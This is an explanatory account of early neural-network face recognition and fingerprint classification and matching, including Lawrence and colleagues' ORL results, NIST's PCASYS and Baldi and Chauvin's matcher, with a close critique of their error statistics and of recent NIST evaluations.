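If a system knows only three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, and its outputs for one picture are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is about 0.28. If the outputs for a second picture are 4, 0 and 0, Anna's share is 0.96 and the confidence is 0.91. The answer is Anna both times, but a program with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would reject the first picture.

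Lawrence and colleagues found that wrong answers had low confidence in one of their best runs, and that the error rate approached zero once the system rejected about 10% of the pictures. The run was unusually good even without rejections, with about 98.5% correct, or three mistakes in 200 pictures. Rejecting 10% means rejecting 20 pictures, at least 17 of which the system would have named correctly. Even with no mistakes in the remaining 180, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.7%, by the usual 95% standard. Rejection makes most sense where, as the team suggested, a camera can take several pictures of the same person until the system is confident about one.

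### Results

The best version misnamed 3.83% of the test pictures. These are the error rates on the ORL pictures, with five training pictures per person:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Self-organising map, then a plain network | 39.6% |
| Eigenfaces, one average per person | 26% |
| Hidden Markov model, simple version | 13% |
| Eigenfaces, every training picture kept | 10.5% |
| Principal components, then the convolutional network | 5.33% |
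| Hidden Markov model, two-dimensional version | 5% |
| Self-organising map, then the convolutional network | 3.83% |

Ferdinando Samaria, who compiled the ORL set, had recognized faces with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences. He slid a window over the picture and treated the strips as a sequence. The better version took four minutes to classify one picture, while the convolutional system took less than half a second. After allowing for their faster computer, Lawrence and colleagues estimated that their method was about 160 times faster.

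The plain network had no filters, and every unit was connected to every input. The team tried five sizes of hidden layer, from 20 units to 500, and 200 units did best. A network that size has roughly 394,000 weights, about twelve times as many as the convolutional one. Lawrence and Giles explain in the patent that a plain network large enough to fit the training pictures acts like a lookup table and does poorly on new ones. It also has to learn a feature separately at each position, so a nose slightly to the left of its position in training reaches weights that were never trained on it.

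The 39.6% may still overstate how badly plain networks do. A version with two hidden layers was wrong 90% of the time, hardly better than guessing, which suggests that it had not trained properly. The team acknowledged that a plain network with several hidden layers might be a fairer comparison and said that such networks were hard to set up and train. Better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the full 36 percentage points.

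The number of training pictures mattered a great deal:

| Training pictures per person | Eigenfaces | Principal components and convolutional network | Self-organising map and convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 15.4% | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

Given one picture of each person, the best system got nearly a third of the answers wrong, even though it had only 40 people to choose from. Police databases often have one picture per person, but Lawrence and colleagues said their work was mainly for recognising a small group of people, with several pictures of each.

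Error also rose with the number of people, from 1.33% for 10 people to 4.33% for 20 and 5.75% for 40. The last figure is higher than the headline 3.83% because the team used a smaller map for this experiment, with five nodes along each side. They did not adjust the system for the smaller groups. Three results are too few to predict the error for 10,000 people, but it would certainly not stay at 5.75%.

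To see which parts of a face the network used, the team took the noise test that Rowley's group had applied to its detector and ran it on 168 small segments of the maps. The eyes, nose, mouth, chin and hair all mattered, whereas the detector had relied mainly on the eyes. Hair is a weaker guide to identity than it appears in this experiment, because people change their hair and all ten pictures of some of the 40 people came from the same period.

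### How much better was it than the alternatives?

The 3.83% is an average over three runs, each with a different random split of the pictures and different starting weights. That is 23 mistakes in 600 attempts, or about eight in each test of 200 pictures. Samaria's two-dimensional hidden Markov model made ten, an error rate of 5%. A system with a true error rate of 5% would make between 7 and 13 mistakes in about two-thirds of such tests, so a difference of two pictures could easily be due to chance. Individual runs of the convolutional system had error rates as low as 1.5%, which shows how much the result depended on the split and the starting weights.

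The choice of map size probably flattered the figure too. The team tried seven sizes:

| Nodes along each side of the map | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5.75% |
| 6 | 6.0% |
| 7 | 5.75% |
| 8 | 3.83% |
| 9 | 3.83% |
| 10 | 4.16% |

Lawrence and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they appear to have chosen the best map size from the test errors. When someone tries seven settings on the same 200 test pictures and reports the lowest error, part of the advantage is luck that would not carry over to new pictures. The usual safeguard is to choose the settings on a separate third set of pictures. With maps of five, six or seven nodes a side, the system did slightly worse than Samaria's model.

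The same problem affects the comparison between the self-organising map and principal components. The map had the lower error rate, 3.83% against 5.33%, but it did worse at the middle sizes. It also did better for every number of training pictures, but in those tests the team kept three principal components, having found elsewhere that one worked best. The evidence that the map helped is therefore weak, and anyone rebuilding the system could reasonably have used principal components, the simpler method.

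The lead over eigenfaces is more solid. Eigenfaces had an error rate of 10.5%, and the convolutional system did better at every map size. It was also ahead for each number of training pictures. Lawrence and colleagues compared it with a stronger version of eigenfaces than the original. Turk and Pentland had averaged each person's training pictures into one point, a method that gave 26% error on the ORL set. Keeping a separate point for each picture cut that to 10.5%.

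That improvement came from changing how the program compared faces, while the eigenfaces stayed the same. Li and Lu (1999) took the idea further in *Face Recognition Using the Nearest Feature Line Method*. They also treated each picture's eigenface numbers as the coordinates of a point, but they drew a line through the points for every pair of training pictures of the same person. They reasoned that a face halfway between two expressions or two angles should lie near that line. Five pictures of a person give ten lines, and the program names the person whose line passes closest to the new picture.

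This method, which used no neural network, had an error rate of 3.125% on the ORL set, averaged over four random splits. Li and Lu called it the lowest reported. The difference from the convolutional network's 3.83% is less than two pictures in 200, too small to show which method is better. But the result does show that a method without a neural network could close most of the gap between eigenfaces and the convolutional network, at least on these pictures.

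By that point the ORL set could no longer separate good methods from slightly better ones, but researchers have kept using it. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a function that downloads it, documented in scikit-learn's *The Olivetti faces dataset*. *Face Recognition using Principal Component Analysis* (2022) reports 94.7% correct for another method that uses a self-organising map and five training pictures per person. Its 5.3% error rate is about the same as the 1996 system reached with principal components.

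### What forty people can show

The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same background, similar distance and, for some people, the same session. A random split therefore puts near-duplicates in both sets. A network could partly succeed by learning a hairstyle that stayed the same, and the test would not reveal it. The Carnegie Mellon detector did much worse on everyday pictures than on studio portraits, and there is no reason to think recognition would suffer less. The ORL pictures cannot show how the system would do with street cameras, poor light, or a photograph taken ten years earlier.

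Lawrence and colleagues do not give the sex, age or ethnic background of the 40 people in the ORL set, and they report no separate error rates for different groups. Li and Lu noted that most images in the ORL set and three other databases they used were of white people, so they added 179 pictures of 47 Chinese students. Their combined set had 1,079 pictures of 137 people, but they published error rates only for the whole set, so readers cannot tell whether the students were harder to recognise.

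Separate error rates for each group in the ORL set would not have helped much, because the best system made only about eight mistakes in each test. If five of the 40 people had belonged to a minority group, they would have supplied 25 test pictures, and a single mistake among them would have meant a 4% error rate. A system could be three times worse for that group without changing its overall error rate.

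### Strangers and newcomers

All of these tests were closed-set, and Lawrence and colleagues say in a footnote that they never tested whether the system could reject somebody outside the group. They add that rejection matters for controlling access to a building, one of the main uses they had in mind.

The program can mistake a stranger for someone it knows, because the 40 shares always add up to 1 and are divided only among the people in the group. In the example with Anna, Ben and Carla, a stranger who resembles Anna enough to produce outputs of 4, 0 and 0 is named Anna with a confidence of 0.91, just as Anna would be. Strangers might usually produce less lopsided outputs, in which case the confidence threshold would catch many of them. The published tests do not show how many, though this number matters most for a door lock. The 10% rejection result covers only doubtful pictures of people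 in the group.

The fixed outputs also make it awkward to add people. A new employee needs a 41st output unit with 750 weights, and the other outputs have to learn to give low values for the new face, so the network needs retraining. Retraining takes hours for 40 people. For a database of a million people, the output layer alone would have 750 million weights, and each person would need several photographs.

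Lawrence and colleagues proposed a way to add people without retraining. The self-organising map could stay as it was, since its output was very similar when they trained it on only 20 of the 40 people. The early layers of the convolutional network could also stay if the original group was varied enough for their features to suit other faces. A nearest-neighbour classifier would replace only the output units. It would store the feature values of each known picture and give a new picture the name attached to the most similar stored one. Adding a person would then mean running a few photographs through the network and saving the results.

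They expected it to matter where the network was cut, because the later layers respond to larger features, which are more closely fitted to the 40 training faces and so less likely to work for anyone else. Comparing stored features would also help with strangers, because a program can return no name when even the closest stored picture is too different.

The patent claims a version with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but Lawrence and colleagues published no error rates for that version. Modern systems compare embeddings in much the same way. Forty people would probably have been too few to learn features that worked for a 41st, since current networks that can recognise new people train on far more faces.

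## Sorting fingerprints into pattern types: the NIST classifiers

The face network of Lawrence and colleagues needed a new output for every new person. Fingerprint classification avoids this problem because the pattern types stay the same however many people are added to the file. In the early 1990s NIST built a series of neural networks for the FBI that sorted prints by type. The best documented is PCASYS, a 1995 program that NIST distributed free with its source code and 2,700 test prints.

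### Why the FBI sorted its prints

*User's Guide to NIST Fingerprint Image Software (NFIS)* (Garris, Watson and colleagues) reports that the FBI had more than 40 million fingerprint cards, most with all ten fingers, and handled up to 60,000 requests a day. *Comparative Performance of Classification Methods for Fingerprints* (Candela and Chellappa, 1993) describes how a search worked. A computer first looked for the name, sex and birth date on the incoming card. If that failed, technicians classified all ten fingerprints by eye, and a machine compared the card's minutiae (the points where ridges end or fork) only with those of cards that had the same classification code. The machine produced a short list, an examiner compared the candidates by eye, and a second examiner checked any match.

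Typing saved the machine most of its work, but an error on one finger could hide the right card from it. The technicians used a system with a very large number of classes. NIST wanted to automate a simpler version with five:

| Type | Ridge pattern | Share of fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | Ridges enter on one side, rise gently and leave on the other | 3.7% |
| Tented arch | Like an arch, but the middle ridges rise steeply | 2.9% |
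| Left loop | Ridges enter from the left, turn back and leave on the left | 33.8% |
| Right loop | The mirror image of a left loop | 31.7% |
| Whorl | Ridges circle or spiral around the centre | 27.9% |

Candela and Chellappa estimated the shares of the five types from more than 22 million cards. Five types on ten fingers give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible combinations, but cards are spread very unevenly among them. Two unrelated fingers have the same type about 29.5% of the time, which is the sum of the squared shares. If a person's ten fingers were independent, two unrelated cards would agree on all ten about once in 200,000 pairs, and a search of 40 million cards would leave about 200 to compare. But one person's fingers tend to resemble each other, so the common combinations contain more cards than independence would predict, and many of the rare ones contain none.

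The borders between types are also less clear than the table suggests. Two landmarks help to tell them apart: the core, at the centre of the pattern, and the delta, where the ridges part in three directions. Under a simple rule for loops in *Massively Parallel Neural Network Fingerprint Classification System* (Wilson, Candela and colleagues, 1992), a print with one core and one delta is a left loop if the core lies to the left of the delta and a right loop otherwise. The rule fails when the core is directly above the delta, which is much how tented arches look. Experts gave two types to 350 of the 2,000 fingers in a NIST test set (Peralta, Triguero and colleagues, 2017, *On the use of convolutional neural networks for robust classification*).

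### From an inked card to 64 numbers

*PCASYS* (Candela, Grother and colleagues, 1995) explains each step of the program. The program starts with a scan of one printed box on a card, which may contain writing and printed lines as well as the fingerprint. It divides the scan into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and marks those that contain ink. To decide what counts as ink, it tries several thresholds and keeps the one that produces the fewest changes between inked and blank blocks. A bad threshold leaves holes in the fingerprint or specks in the background, and both add changes.

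The program then strips the outer layer of blocks from the inked area three times to remove thin lines, and keeps only the largest remaining patch. It fits straight lines to the patch's left, right and top edges to measure the print's tilt, then cuts out an upright rectangle of 512 by 480 pixels. It positions the rectangle at the top of the patch because only the last joint of the finger matters for the pattern type.

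The next step strengthens the ridges. Within a small square of the print, the ridges form regular stripes, while ink spots and breaks do not repeat. A Fourier transform describes the square as a sum of waves, each represented by a complex number X + iY whose size is the wave's strength. The program discards the slowest and fastest waves and changes each of the others to

```
(X² + Y²)^0.3 × (X + iY)
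```

If the ridges have a strength of 10 and some noise has a strength of 1, the formula multiplies the ridge wave by 100^0.3, or about 4, and the noise by 1, so the ridges go from 10 to about 40 times as strong as the noise. The program does this in overlapping squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so it can adapt to ridges that are wider in one part of the finger than in another.

The program then measures which way the ridges run. At each pixel it adds up the brightness along eight short lines pointing in different directions. On a dark ridge, the line with the lowest total runs along the ridge, and in a light valley, the line with the highest total runs along the valley. The program averages these directions over squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a grid of 28 by 30 directions.

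The averaging needs care. Suppose two pixels on a nearly horizontal ridge have directions of 2 and 178 degrees. Their plain average is 90 degrees, which is vertical. Rowley's router network for tilted faces had a similar problem and solved it by adding arrows, but that is not enough here. A face turned by 180 degrees is upside down, while a ridge turned by 180 degrees is the same ridge. PCASYS therefore doubles each angle θ before turning it into an arrow, and stores the pair

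```
(cos 2θ, sin 2θ)
```

Doubling ridge angles of 2 and 178 degrees gives 4 and 356 degrees, and the average of arrows drawn at those angles points to 0, which is horizontal. Ridges at 0 and 90 degrees become arrows pointing in opposite directions, which cancel out. The length of the average arrow therefore measures how clear the local ridge direction is, and smudged areas produce short arrows.

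Two prints of the same type can differ in the computer's data because one finger landed lower on the card. To correct this, the program finds where the ridges in each row of the grid switch from rising to falling, scores how well they form an arch there, and picks the place with the best score. In a loop this point is close to the core. Arches have no true core, but the method still finds a consistent point in them. The program then shifts the grid to put that point in a standard position.

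The grid now holds 28 × 30 × 2 = 1,680 numbers. The program multiplies each block of four directions by a weight. There are only 210 weights, and tuning on the training prints made those for the central blocks the largest. Principal components, the method behind eigenfaces, then reduce the 1,680 numbers to 64. When the team instead let the tuning choose any linear transformation of the 64 numbers, the error on the training prints fell sharply, but the results on new prints were "disastrous".

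*Comparison of FFT Fingerprint Filtering Methods for Neural Network Classification* (1994) shows how much the preparation mattered. Watson, Candela and Grother tested an earlier version on two sets of 270 cards from the FBI's work at the time, using the prints in one set as examples and those in the other as the test, then swapping the sets.

| Preparation | Error, first test | Error, second test |
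|---|---|---|
| No alignment or ridge strengthening | 18.9% | 21.3% |
| Alignment | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Alignment, with more directions measured near the centre | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| The same, with ridge strengthening | 13.7% | 13.2% |

These steps removed about a third of the errors without changing the classifier. PCASYS later went back to evenly spaced directions because the team suspected that the denser measurements had helped only by giving the centre more weight, and the 210 weights did that directly.

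### The probabilistic network and the whorl detector

The 64 numbers go to a probabilistic neural network, a design by Donald Specht. It keeps the 64 numbers of every training print, in this case 24,300 prints from 2,430 cards. For a new print w, it computes a total for each type i:

```
a_i = Σ_j exp(−β × ‖w − x_j‖²)
```

Here x_j is a stored print of type i, ‖w − x_j‖² is its squared distance from the new print, and β sets how quickly a stored print's contribution shrinks with distance. A stored print identical to the new one adds 1 to its type's total, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The classifier chooses the type with the largest total, and its confidence is that type's share of the sum of all the totals.

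Suppose β is 1 and there are five stored prints. Two whorls lie at squared distances of 0.5 and 5, and three left loops at 0.7, 1 and 2. The whorls contribute a total of 0.61 and the loops 1.00. The closest stored print is a whorl, but the network classifies the new print as a left loop with a confidence of 62%.

This is a neural network mostly in name, since it needs no backpropagation and tuning sets only β and the regional weights. Each type's total grows with the number of stored prints of that type. At their natural frequencies, 24,300 prints would include about 8,200 left loops and 700 tented arches, so in an area where prints of either type are equally likely to fall, the left loops' total would be about 12 times as large. Favouring common types keeps the total number of errors down, but more of the rare types are misclassified.

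In the 1994 tests, Watson and colleagues rejected the 35% of prints with the lowest confidence and examined the remaining errors. About 45% were double loop whorls, which resemble ordinary loops, about 15% were whorls with only a few complete circles at the centre, and another 10% were tented arches. After examining these errors, the team added a separate detector for whorls.

The detector starts at points in the grid and follows the ridge flow in both directions, tracing a smooth path that is not diverted by small scars and forks. It then checks whether the path has a section shaped like a bowl. Ridges in arches and loops curve over the centre, but in a whorl they also curve underneath it. The detector often misses whorls but hardly ever reports one that is not there, so whenever it finds a bowl, the program classifies the print as a whorl. The program sets the confidence to 1 if the network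 also chose whorl and to 0.9 if it chose another type. For the first test print distributed with the program, the network chose right loop with a confidence of 0.66, but the detector found a bowl and the program correctly changed the answer to whorl.

PCASYS can also reject prints when its confidence is low. At every rejection level, the error rate among the accepted prints is lower with the detector than without it.

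### How much the neural networks added

NIST's first system, in 1992, used a multilayer perceptron, a neural network with a hidden layer, trained on examples. Wilson and colleagues tested it on 2,000 prints, 400 of each type. It classified about 80% correctly, and 88% when it could reject a tenth of the prints. On prints in their natural proportions, accuracy reached 94%, because loops and whorls, which are more common, are easier to classify than arches. Arches and tented arches caused the most trouble, so the team merged them into one class and used a second network to separate them afterwards. The second network classified 85% of them correctly on a test with equal numbers of each type, but the whole system reached 80.7%, about the same as a single network.

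A year later Candela and Chellappa compared nine classifiers on the same features. They weighted the errors by the natural shares of the types.

| Classifier | How it decides | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean minimum distance | Closest average print | 26.2% |
| Quadratic minimum distance | Closest average, allowing for each type's spread | 12.8% |
| Normal | Fits a bell-shaped distribution to each type | 11.3% |
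| Nearest neighbour | Type of the most similar stored print | 9.0% |
| Weighted neighbours | Vote among the most similar stored prints | 8.9% |
| Radial basis functions, version 1 | Trained network with bell-shaped units | 8.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Trained network with ordinary units | 8.2% |
| Radial basis functions, version 2 | Trained network with a different unit shape | 8.1% |
| Probabilistic neural network | Sum of similarities to all stored prints | 7.2% |

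The neural networks took the top four places, but Candela and Chellappa called the differences between classifiers "significant but not dramatic". The multilayer perceptron beat the vote among neighbours by 0.7 percentage points, which is about the standard error of each rate with 400 test prints per type. The probabilistic network did better, but it resembles the neighbour methods in comparing a new print with every stored one. The table is therefore weak evidence that training a network was the important step. Better preparation of the prints improved results more in the 1994 tests than switching from nearest neighbour to the best network did here.

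The error rates are also too low, because the classifiers were trained on first impressions of 2,000 fingers and tested on second impressions of the same fingers. Candela and colleagues warned against this in 1995, since two impressions of one finger are usually much more alike than two prints chosen at random. According to Watson and colleagues, testing this way lowers the error of a probabilistic network by three to four percentage points. It probably also distorts the ranking of the classifiers. The nearest-neighbour methods and the probabilistic network store every training print, including the other impression of each test finger, so they have more to gain from the overlap than the trained networks do.

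Candela and Chellappa also tried many settings for each method on the same test prints and reported the lowest error. Lawrence and colleagues seem to have chosen the size of their map in the same way. Both sets of results may therefore be too favorable.

### What the average error hides

The PCASYS test did not share fingers between training and testing. It used 2,700 prints from 270 new cards, and the program got 2,490 right, an error rate of 7.78%. Candela and colleagues also published a confusion matrix, a table that shows what the program called the prints of each type. The rows are the true types:

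| True type | Arch | Left loop | Right loop | Scar | Tented arch | Whorl | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch (49) | 43 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 87.8% |
| Left loop (804) | 4 | 779 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 96.9% |
| Right loop (735) | 4 | 11 | 696 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 94.7% |
| Scar (5) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Tented arch (84) | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 28.6% |
| Whorl (1,023) | 2 | 45 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 948 | 92.7% |

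PCASYS has a sixth category for prints too badly scarred to classify. It never assigned a print to that category, so it misclassified all five scarred prints in the test. The team included them to avoid making the result look better than it was.

Tented arches are the more serious failure. PCASYS classified only 24 of 84 correctly, too few for chance to explain, and its true accuracy on them is very likely below 40%. Tented arches made up 3% of the prints but 29% of the errors. The overall error rate barely reflects this. If PCASYS had never called anything a tented arch, its error rate would have risen from 7.8% to at most 8.7%. A buyer comparing those two rates would have no reason to suspect that one program could not recognise an entire type.

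Merging the two kinds of arch would have corrected 23 errors and lowered the error rate to 6.9%, but it would not have solved the problem, because the network classified 40 of the 60 misread tented arches as loops. One would expect this from a network that adds up similarities and has about twenty times as many loops as tented arches in memory.

With the five types weighted equally and scars left out, PCASYS's average success rate is 80%, the same as the 1992 network scored on equal numbers of each type. The 1992 test was easier because it used fingers that were also in the training set, so PCASYS was probably the better program. But much of the gap between 80% and 92% comes from the mix of prints in the test.

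The error rate per finger is also a poor guide to how often a whole card is classified correctly, since all ten types must be right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be 0.922¹⁰, or about 44%. It would be about 55% for a card with no tented arch or scar, and about 17% for a card with one tented arch, because the classifier gets that finger wrong more than two times in three. Errors are not independent, since a badly inked card is likely to have several, so the share of fully correct cards is probably higher than 44%. Candela and colleagues did not report this share, although they could have counted it from the 270 cards.

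The effect of a classification error depends on how the search uses the types. If the matcher compares only cards with exactly the same ten types, one misclassified finger excludes the person's record, and the system reports no match for someone who is in the file. People with tented arches would be missed more often than others for a reason unrelated to print quality.

Rejecting some prints reduces this problem, because a search can ignore any finger the program left unclassified. Each ignored finger makes the list of cards about 3.4 times longer, which is acceptable when ten fingers cut the file to one card in 200,000. But the remaining errors still add up across the fingers. In the 1994 tests on current FBI cards, rejecting 10% of the prints reduced the error among the others from about 13.5% to about 9%. If errors on different fingers were independent, the share of cards with no wrong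 type would rise from 23% to 43%.

Another remedy is to search the rest of the file whenever the first search finds nothing. This recovers the missed records, but the system can't tell whether the program misclassified a finger or the person was never in the file, so it would have to search the whole file for every newcomer. Garris and colleagues say background checks were approaching half of the FBI's workload, and most of those checks are on people with no criminal record.

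### Convolutional networks and present use

Wilson and colleagues predicted in 1992 that 99% accuracy was possible, partly because accuracy on handwritten digits had risen from about 89% to nearly 99% with more data and better preparation. They estimated that cutting the error from 10% to 1% would take 81 times as many training prints.

Peralta and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the problem 25 years later. Their network passes a 227-by-227-pixel image through four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the last of which has an output for each type. Training sets the filters directly from labelled prints, so the network has no separate steps for measuring ridge directions or finding the core. It also classifies every print, while some older methods reject prints when they cannot find the landmarks they need.

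They used artificial prints from a program that imitates fingerprints at a chosen quality, as well as the 1992 NIST prints.

| Test prints | Convolutional network | Best older method without rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, clean | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| Artificial, ordinary quality | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| Artificial, varied quality | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| NIST, first impressions | 90.7% | 87.5% |
| NIST, second impressions | 88.9% | 87.0% |

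The network reached the predicted 99% only on artificial prints. On real ones it gained two to three percentage points over the older methods. A combination of older methods did better, with 92.8% and 91.6%, while rejecting about 5% of the NIST prints. Each artificial set had 10,000 prints, but each NIST set had only 1,650, which left little to train on. A larger network did worse on the NIST prints, at about 85%, as expected with so few examples. These results are not directly comparable with PCASYS's 92.2%, because arches are far more common in the NIST set than in a normal file.

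Tented arches, a rare type, remained the hardest to classify. In a further test with 30,000 clean artificial prints, the network classified 99.6% correctly, including every plain arch. It misclassified 40 of 870 tented arches, or 4.6%, about ten times the 0.4% rate for left loops. That gap is still far smaller than in PCASYS.

The NIST figures make the task look easier than it is, because Peralta and colleagues followed an earlier study in removing the 350 fingers that experts had assigned two types. This cut the tented arches from 400 to 123, while no other type lost more than 27. Other researchers have avoided the problem by merging types. *Fingerprint Classification Based on Depth Neural Network* (2014) describes a deep network that treats arches and tented arches as one type, on the grounds that they are rare, hard to separate and sometimes ambiguous even to experts. *Persistent homology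 machine learning for fingerprint classification* (2017) uses only arch, loop and whorl, because its 258 crime-scene prints included too few examples of the rare types to train on. Both choices are reasonable, but accuracy on three or four types cannot be compared with accuracy on five.

There is also a limit to what a better classifier can save. Peralta and colleagues estimate how much of the file a search must cover when it uses one finger and falls back on the whole file after a typing error. With p for a type's share of the file and q for the classifier's accuracy on that type, the average is

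```
share searched = Σ p × [1 − q × (1 − p)]
```

Because most people have loops or whorls, even a perfect classifier would leave 29.5% of the file to search when pattern types occur at their natural frequencies. The accuracies in the PCASYS table give about 35%, and the convolutional network reached 29.8% on clean artificial prints. A perfect classifier would therefore save only a few percentage points more.

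Using the types of several fingers narrows the search much more, and very large files still use pattern types this way. Fischer (2019), a thesis on the subject, puts the FBI's database at around 230 million fingerprints, which would take a long time to compare one by one, and groups people by the types of several fingers. NIST was still distributing PCASYS in 2012, by then with a multilayer perceptron as well. Other systems use indexing, which gives each print a position on a continuous scale and searches nearby positions, so that a print on the border between two types is not assigned to the wrong one.

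Peralta and colleagues suggest another way to deal with borderline prints, which is to have the network classify both the stored print and the new one. The search then succeeds whenever the two answers agree, even if both are wrong, and an expert's label matters only for training. On the NIST prints, the network gave both impressions of a finger the same type 91% of the time, so about one finger in eleven would still have gone to the wrong part of the file.

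A phone or door lock does not need to sort prints by pattern type, because it compares a finger with only a few stored prints. In a very large file, the pattern type only shortens the list of candidates, and a separate comparison is needed to determine whether any of them came from the same finger.

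## Deciding whether two fingerprints match, and for whom it fails

Most fingerprint matching has relied on minutiae, the ridge endings and forks that the FBI's search machine compared. A finger never lands in quite the same place twice, so a minutiae matcher compares the distances between points, which hardly change when the finger shifts or turns, rather than just their positions. Suppose three points in one print lie at pixel coordinates (0, 0), (30, 40) and (60, 0). They are 50, 50 and 60 pixels apart. If another print has three points with the same spacing, and the ridges meet them at the same relative angles, the matcher counts them as agreeing wherever they lie. The more points it can link this way, the higher the score. Skin stretches, so the matcher has to tolerate small differences in distance, and a wider tolerance produces more chance agreements between different people's prints.

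According to *Digital Computing* (1993), an article in Caltech's magazine, a fingerprint has 100 or more minutiae, and a dozen matching ones usually satisfied an American court. Comparing every minutia in one print with every minutia in another can therefore mean checking over 10,000 pairs. The program must first find the minutiae, and a twitch of the finger can leave a false fork on the card.

### Baldi and Chauvin's network

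Pierre Baldi, of Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Yves Chauvin, of Stanford, let a network learn what to compare. They first asked the FBI for prints, but the FBI wanted to investigate them, and its files would have been of little use because the network needed several prints of each finger. They collected their own by having twenty colleagues press an index finger on a glass prism on five days, without anyone wiping the prism in between.

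The program finds the centre of a new print and cuts out a square of 105 by 105 pixels just below it. It slides this over a 65 by 65 square from the stored print and picks the best alignment among 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions. It does the same for prints from different fingers, so the network compares those prints too at the position where they look most alike. The program then trims the larger square to the overlap and shrinks both squares to 32 by 32.

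Two learned filters scan both squares, each producing a 6 by 6 grid of numbers between 0 and 1 for each print. For each filter, the program subtracts one print's grid from the other's and squares the differences, giving 72 values in total, all close to zero if the prints agree. Baldi said that one filter seemed to respond to lines at a particular angle, perhaps 45 degrees, but that it would be hard to prove the others detected minutiae.

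A Bayesian rule turns the differences into a probability. For each difference, the rule asks how much more often a difference of that size occurs between prints of one finger than between prints of two fingers. It multiplies these ratios together:

```
odds after = odds before × r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_72
probability = odds after / (1 + odds after)
```

If there were only three differences, with ratios of 4, 3 and 0.5, and a match and a non-match were equally likely beforehand, the odds of a match would be 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If only one pair in 25 came from the same finger, the prior odds would be 1 to 24, and the same evidence would give a probability of 0.20. Multiplying the ratios treats the differences as independent, but neighbouring patches of a print share ridges, so the real network's probabilities were probably too close to 0 or 1. Its outputs were generally above 0.8 for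 pairs it classified as matches and below 0.2 for the rest.

The network had only about 100 adjustable numbers, compared with the 2,905 connections in the smaller of Rowley's main face detectors, so a few hundred training pairs were enough.

### What twenty people can show

*Neural Networks for Fingerprint Recognition* (Baldi and Chauvin, 1993) reports an error rate below 0.5%. Its 100 prints make 4,950 pairs, of which 300 were used for training and 4,650 for testing. Only 200 of the 4,950 pairs come from the same finger, so a program that always answered "different" would be wrong 4% of the time.

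According to Caltech, the errors were about evenly split between false matches and false non-matches. This probably means that both rates were about 0.5%, which would be one false non-match and some 22 false matches. If it meant equal numbers, about 12 of the roughly 23 errors would be false non-matches, or at least 6% of the same-finger pairs. But Caltech also says that a stricter setting removed every false match and raised the false non-match rate to 4%, which is impossible if that rate was already at least 6%. At a false match rate of 0.5%, a lock would open for one stranger in 200, which is too many. With the stricter setting, the owner would have to try again about once in 25 attempts.

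Even zero false matches proves little here. The comparisons between different people involve only 190 pairs of fingers, each compared up to 25 times, and a system that falsely matched 1% of such pairs would make no errors on 190 of them about 15% of the time. The test pairs also came from the same 20 fingers as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show how well the network would do on new fingers.

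It was also slow, taking 20 to 25 seconds per comparison on a personal computer. Baldi thought this was reasonable for checking passports but annoying for a car door. Even at a millisecond per comparison, searching the FBI's two billion prints would have taken more than three weeks.

### Current matchers and their error rates

Baldi and Chauvin's program had to align every new pair of prints. Newer systems avoid this by computing an embedding once for each print. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) used a network modelled on DeepPrint, whose embedding is a list of 512 numbers, half from a branch that learns ridge texture and half from one that learns from a map of the minutiae. The program compares two prints by computing the cosine of the angle between their lists, which takes a few hundred multiplications, whereas a minutiae matcher may check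 thousands of pairings. A single short list loses local detail, though, and *UoU* (2026) describes more recent representations that keep more of it.

Researchers still use minutiae to match fingerprints. Anil Jain of Michigan State University, who has worked on fingerprints for decades, said in *Automating Detective Work*, a Communications of the ACM article, that adding minutiae to a neural network makes it more accurate. Researchers were still publishing hand-designed minutiae detectors in October 2026, when *Revisiting Handcrafted Minutiae Detection* offered one as an open-source baseline.

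On clean prints, matching is now extremely accurate. NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) gives the results of an algorithm that the Japanese company NEC submitted in June. These are the shares of enrolled people it missed when one search in 1,000 for a person not in the file was allowed to return a false match:

| Fingers searched | People in the file | Missed |
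|---|---|---|
| Both index fingers | 1.6 million | 0.04% |
| Four fingers of the left hand | 3 million | 0.30% |
| Four fingers of the right hand | 3 million | 0.17% |
| Four fingers of both hands | 3 million | 0.04% |
| All ten, rolled | 5 million | 0.03% |

One false match per 1,000 searches of 1.6 million people is about one in 1.6 billion comparisons. Baldi and Chauvin could not have measured even a rate of one in 1,600. About 10,000 of the index-finger searches were for people in the file, so a miss rate of 0.04% is about four misses, and differences this small between companies mean little.

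The prints are the ones NIST used in its 2012 test, so the figures show progress in software but not whether scanners or operators have improved. NIST says it tests the algorithms and not the complete system around them. The report card also gives no results by age or sex, so it doesn't show whether the few misses fall mostly on one group.

### Crime-scene prints

A person at a scanner can try again if the print is poor, but a burglar's print may be a smudged corner of one finger on a textured surface. NIST's *ELFT Report Card* (2026) shows how an algorithm from the company Innovatrics performed on four sets of such prints in July. Each search covered about 1.6 million people.

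| Source of the prints | Prints | Correct source not ranked first | Not among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved FBI cases | 516 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| US Department of Defense | 5,257 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| FBI Laboratory | 49 | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Fingerprint capture experiment | 2,272 | 25.1% | 21.5% |

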